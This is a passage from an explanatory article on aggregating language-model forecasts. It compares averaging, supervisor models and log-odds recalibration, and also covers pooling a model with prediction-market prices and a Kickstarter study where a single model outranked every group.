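| Supervisor model reads all ten and gives its own forecast | 0.1168 |
| Supervisor model searches for more news first | 0.1125 |
| Mean, with its log odds multiplied by 1.73 | 0.1076 |

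The gain from averaging equals the sources' mean squared distance from their average, which was about 0.004 for the ten runs. The runs typically differed from their average by only 6 or 7 percentage points, so the median and the trimmed mean could hardly differ much from the mean. On a larger set of questions, the first five runs produced most of the gain, and the next ten added little.

A supervisor that reads the ten explanations in effect chooses new weights for every question. Two of the three supervisors did worse than the plain mean. Alur and colleagues found that supervisor models gave too much weight to outlying opinions. The model that had to choose a single forecast picked one of the three worst on 7% of the questions.

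The successful supervisor instead identified points on which the ten runs differed, such as how often similar events had happened before, and searched for new information to resolve them. Its forecast replaced the equally weighted mean only if it expressed high confidence in the change. It improved on the mean by 0.0015, less than the gain from averaging the runs.

Correcting the strength brought a larger gain. The factor of 1.73 is √3, the value that Neyman and Roughgarden's formula approaches as the number of sources grows. Alur and colleagues chose it in advance to avoid fitting it to the test data. Fitting the correction to the other questions in the same set gave 0.1071, hardly better than the fixed factor. Fitting it to a different set of questions gave 0.1104, which was worse than the fixed factor but better than no correction.

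(The complete system, with its supervisor, also scores 0.1076, so these figures don't show how much the supervisor adds once the forecasts have the right strength.)

The formula was meant for sources with separate evidence, which ten runs of one system mostly lack. According to Alur and colleagues, the correction also works because the model hedges. It may give 0.6 when 0.85 would be right, or stay at or below 0.95 when the answer is already certain. They suspect that training on human feedback causes this hedging.

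These models were not confident enough, whereas the average of Douven's models was far too confident. Douven's models answered from memory about events after their training, while Alur and colleagues' system could read recent news. An amount of recalibration that suits one set-up can therefore make forecasts worse in another. Multiplying the log odds by 1.73 would have moved Douven's average, which was already worse than always saying 50%, even closer to 0 or 1.

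### A model and a market

Alur and colleagues also used an ordinary linear pool to estimate relative weights for two distinct sources, their system and the price on a prediction market, which reflects the bets of many people. To score the combination, they predicted each question using weights fitted to the other questions.

| Questions | System alone | Market alone | Learned weight for the system | Combined |
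|---|---|---|---|---|
| 76 from ForecastBench | 0.075 | 0.097 | 0.87 | 0.079 |
| 1,610 from actively traded markets | 0.126 | 0.111 | 0.33 | 0.106 |

On the larger set, the combination beat both sources, even though the system was less accurate than the market. The system's forecasts evidently contained information that the market price didn't reflect. On the smaller set, the combination did worse than the system alone. The weight on that set was very uncertain, with a 95% interval from 0.42 to 1.00.

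Applying the formula for two sources to these figures gives a plain average a score of about 0.107 on the larger set and 0.079 on the smaller one. Learned weights therefore improved on equal weights by only about 0.001 on the larger set and not at all on the smaller one. Most of the benefit on the larger set came from combining the two sources rather than from learning their weights.

The larger set also contains less evidence than its size suggests, because it covers 322 markets at five dates each and so has outcomes for only 322 events. That is still enough to estimate one weight, since the expected loss from estimating it is around 0.0003. But the best combination put most of the weight on the system in the first set and on the market in the second. Using the first set's weight on the second would have scored about 0.119, worse than the market alone.

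### When one model beats the group

Combining models doesn't always beat using the best one. In *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde (2026) asked language models and people to predict which of 30 technology projects would raise the most money on Kickstarter, a website where the public funds new products. They recorded the predictions while fundraising was under way, so no model could have memorized the results.

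Each model compared every project with every other, in both orders, and Csaszar and colleagues ranked the projects by how many comparisons they won. The best model's ranking, from Gemini 2.5 Pro, had a rank correlation of 0.74 with the money the projects raised. The versions of GPT-5, apart from the smallest, reached 0.67 to 0.71, and the best of three investors reached 0.45. No group of models, people or both outperformed Gemini.

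The 19 models varied widely in accuracy, so the weaker members of a group could easily dilute its best one, as Ada diluted Ben. Adding more versions of the same model would also have contributed little, since most GPT-5 versions gave rankings that correlated at 0.80 to 0.97 with one another.

But Gemini was identified as the best model only after the results were known. Thirty projects are too few to reliably separate models of similar accuracy, so another model might have come first on the next 30. Someone choosing beforehand would have had to compare the group with the model that looked best at the time. Peng and colleagues also identified their strongest model in hindsight, which is one reason so few plain averages matched it.

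The Kickstarter study also measured only ranking. The models named the more likely winner of each pair but gave no probabilities, so their calibration couldn't be assessed. Much of the improvement in the other experiments came from correcting the strength of forecasts, which couldn't have changed these rankings.
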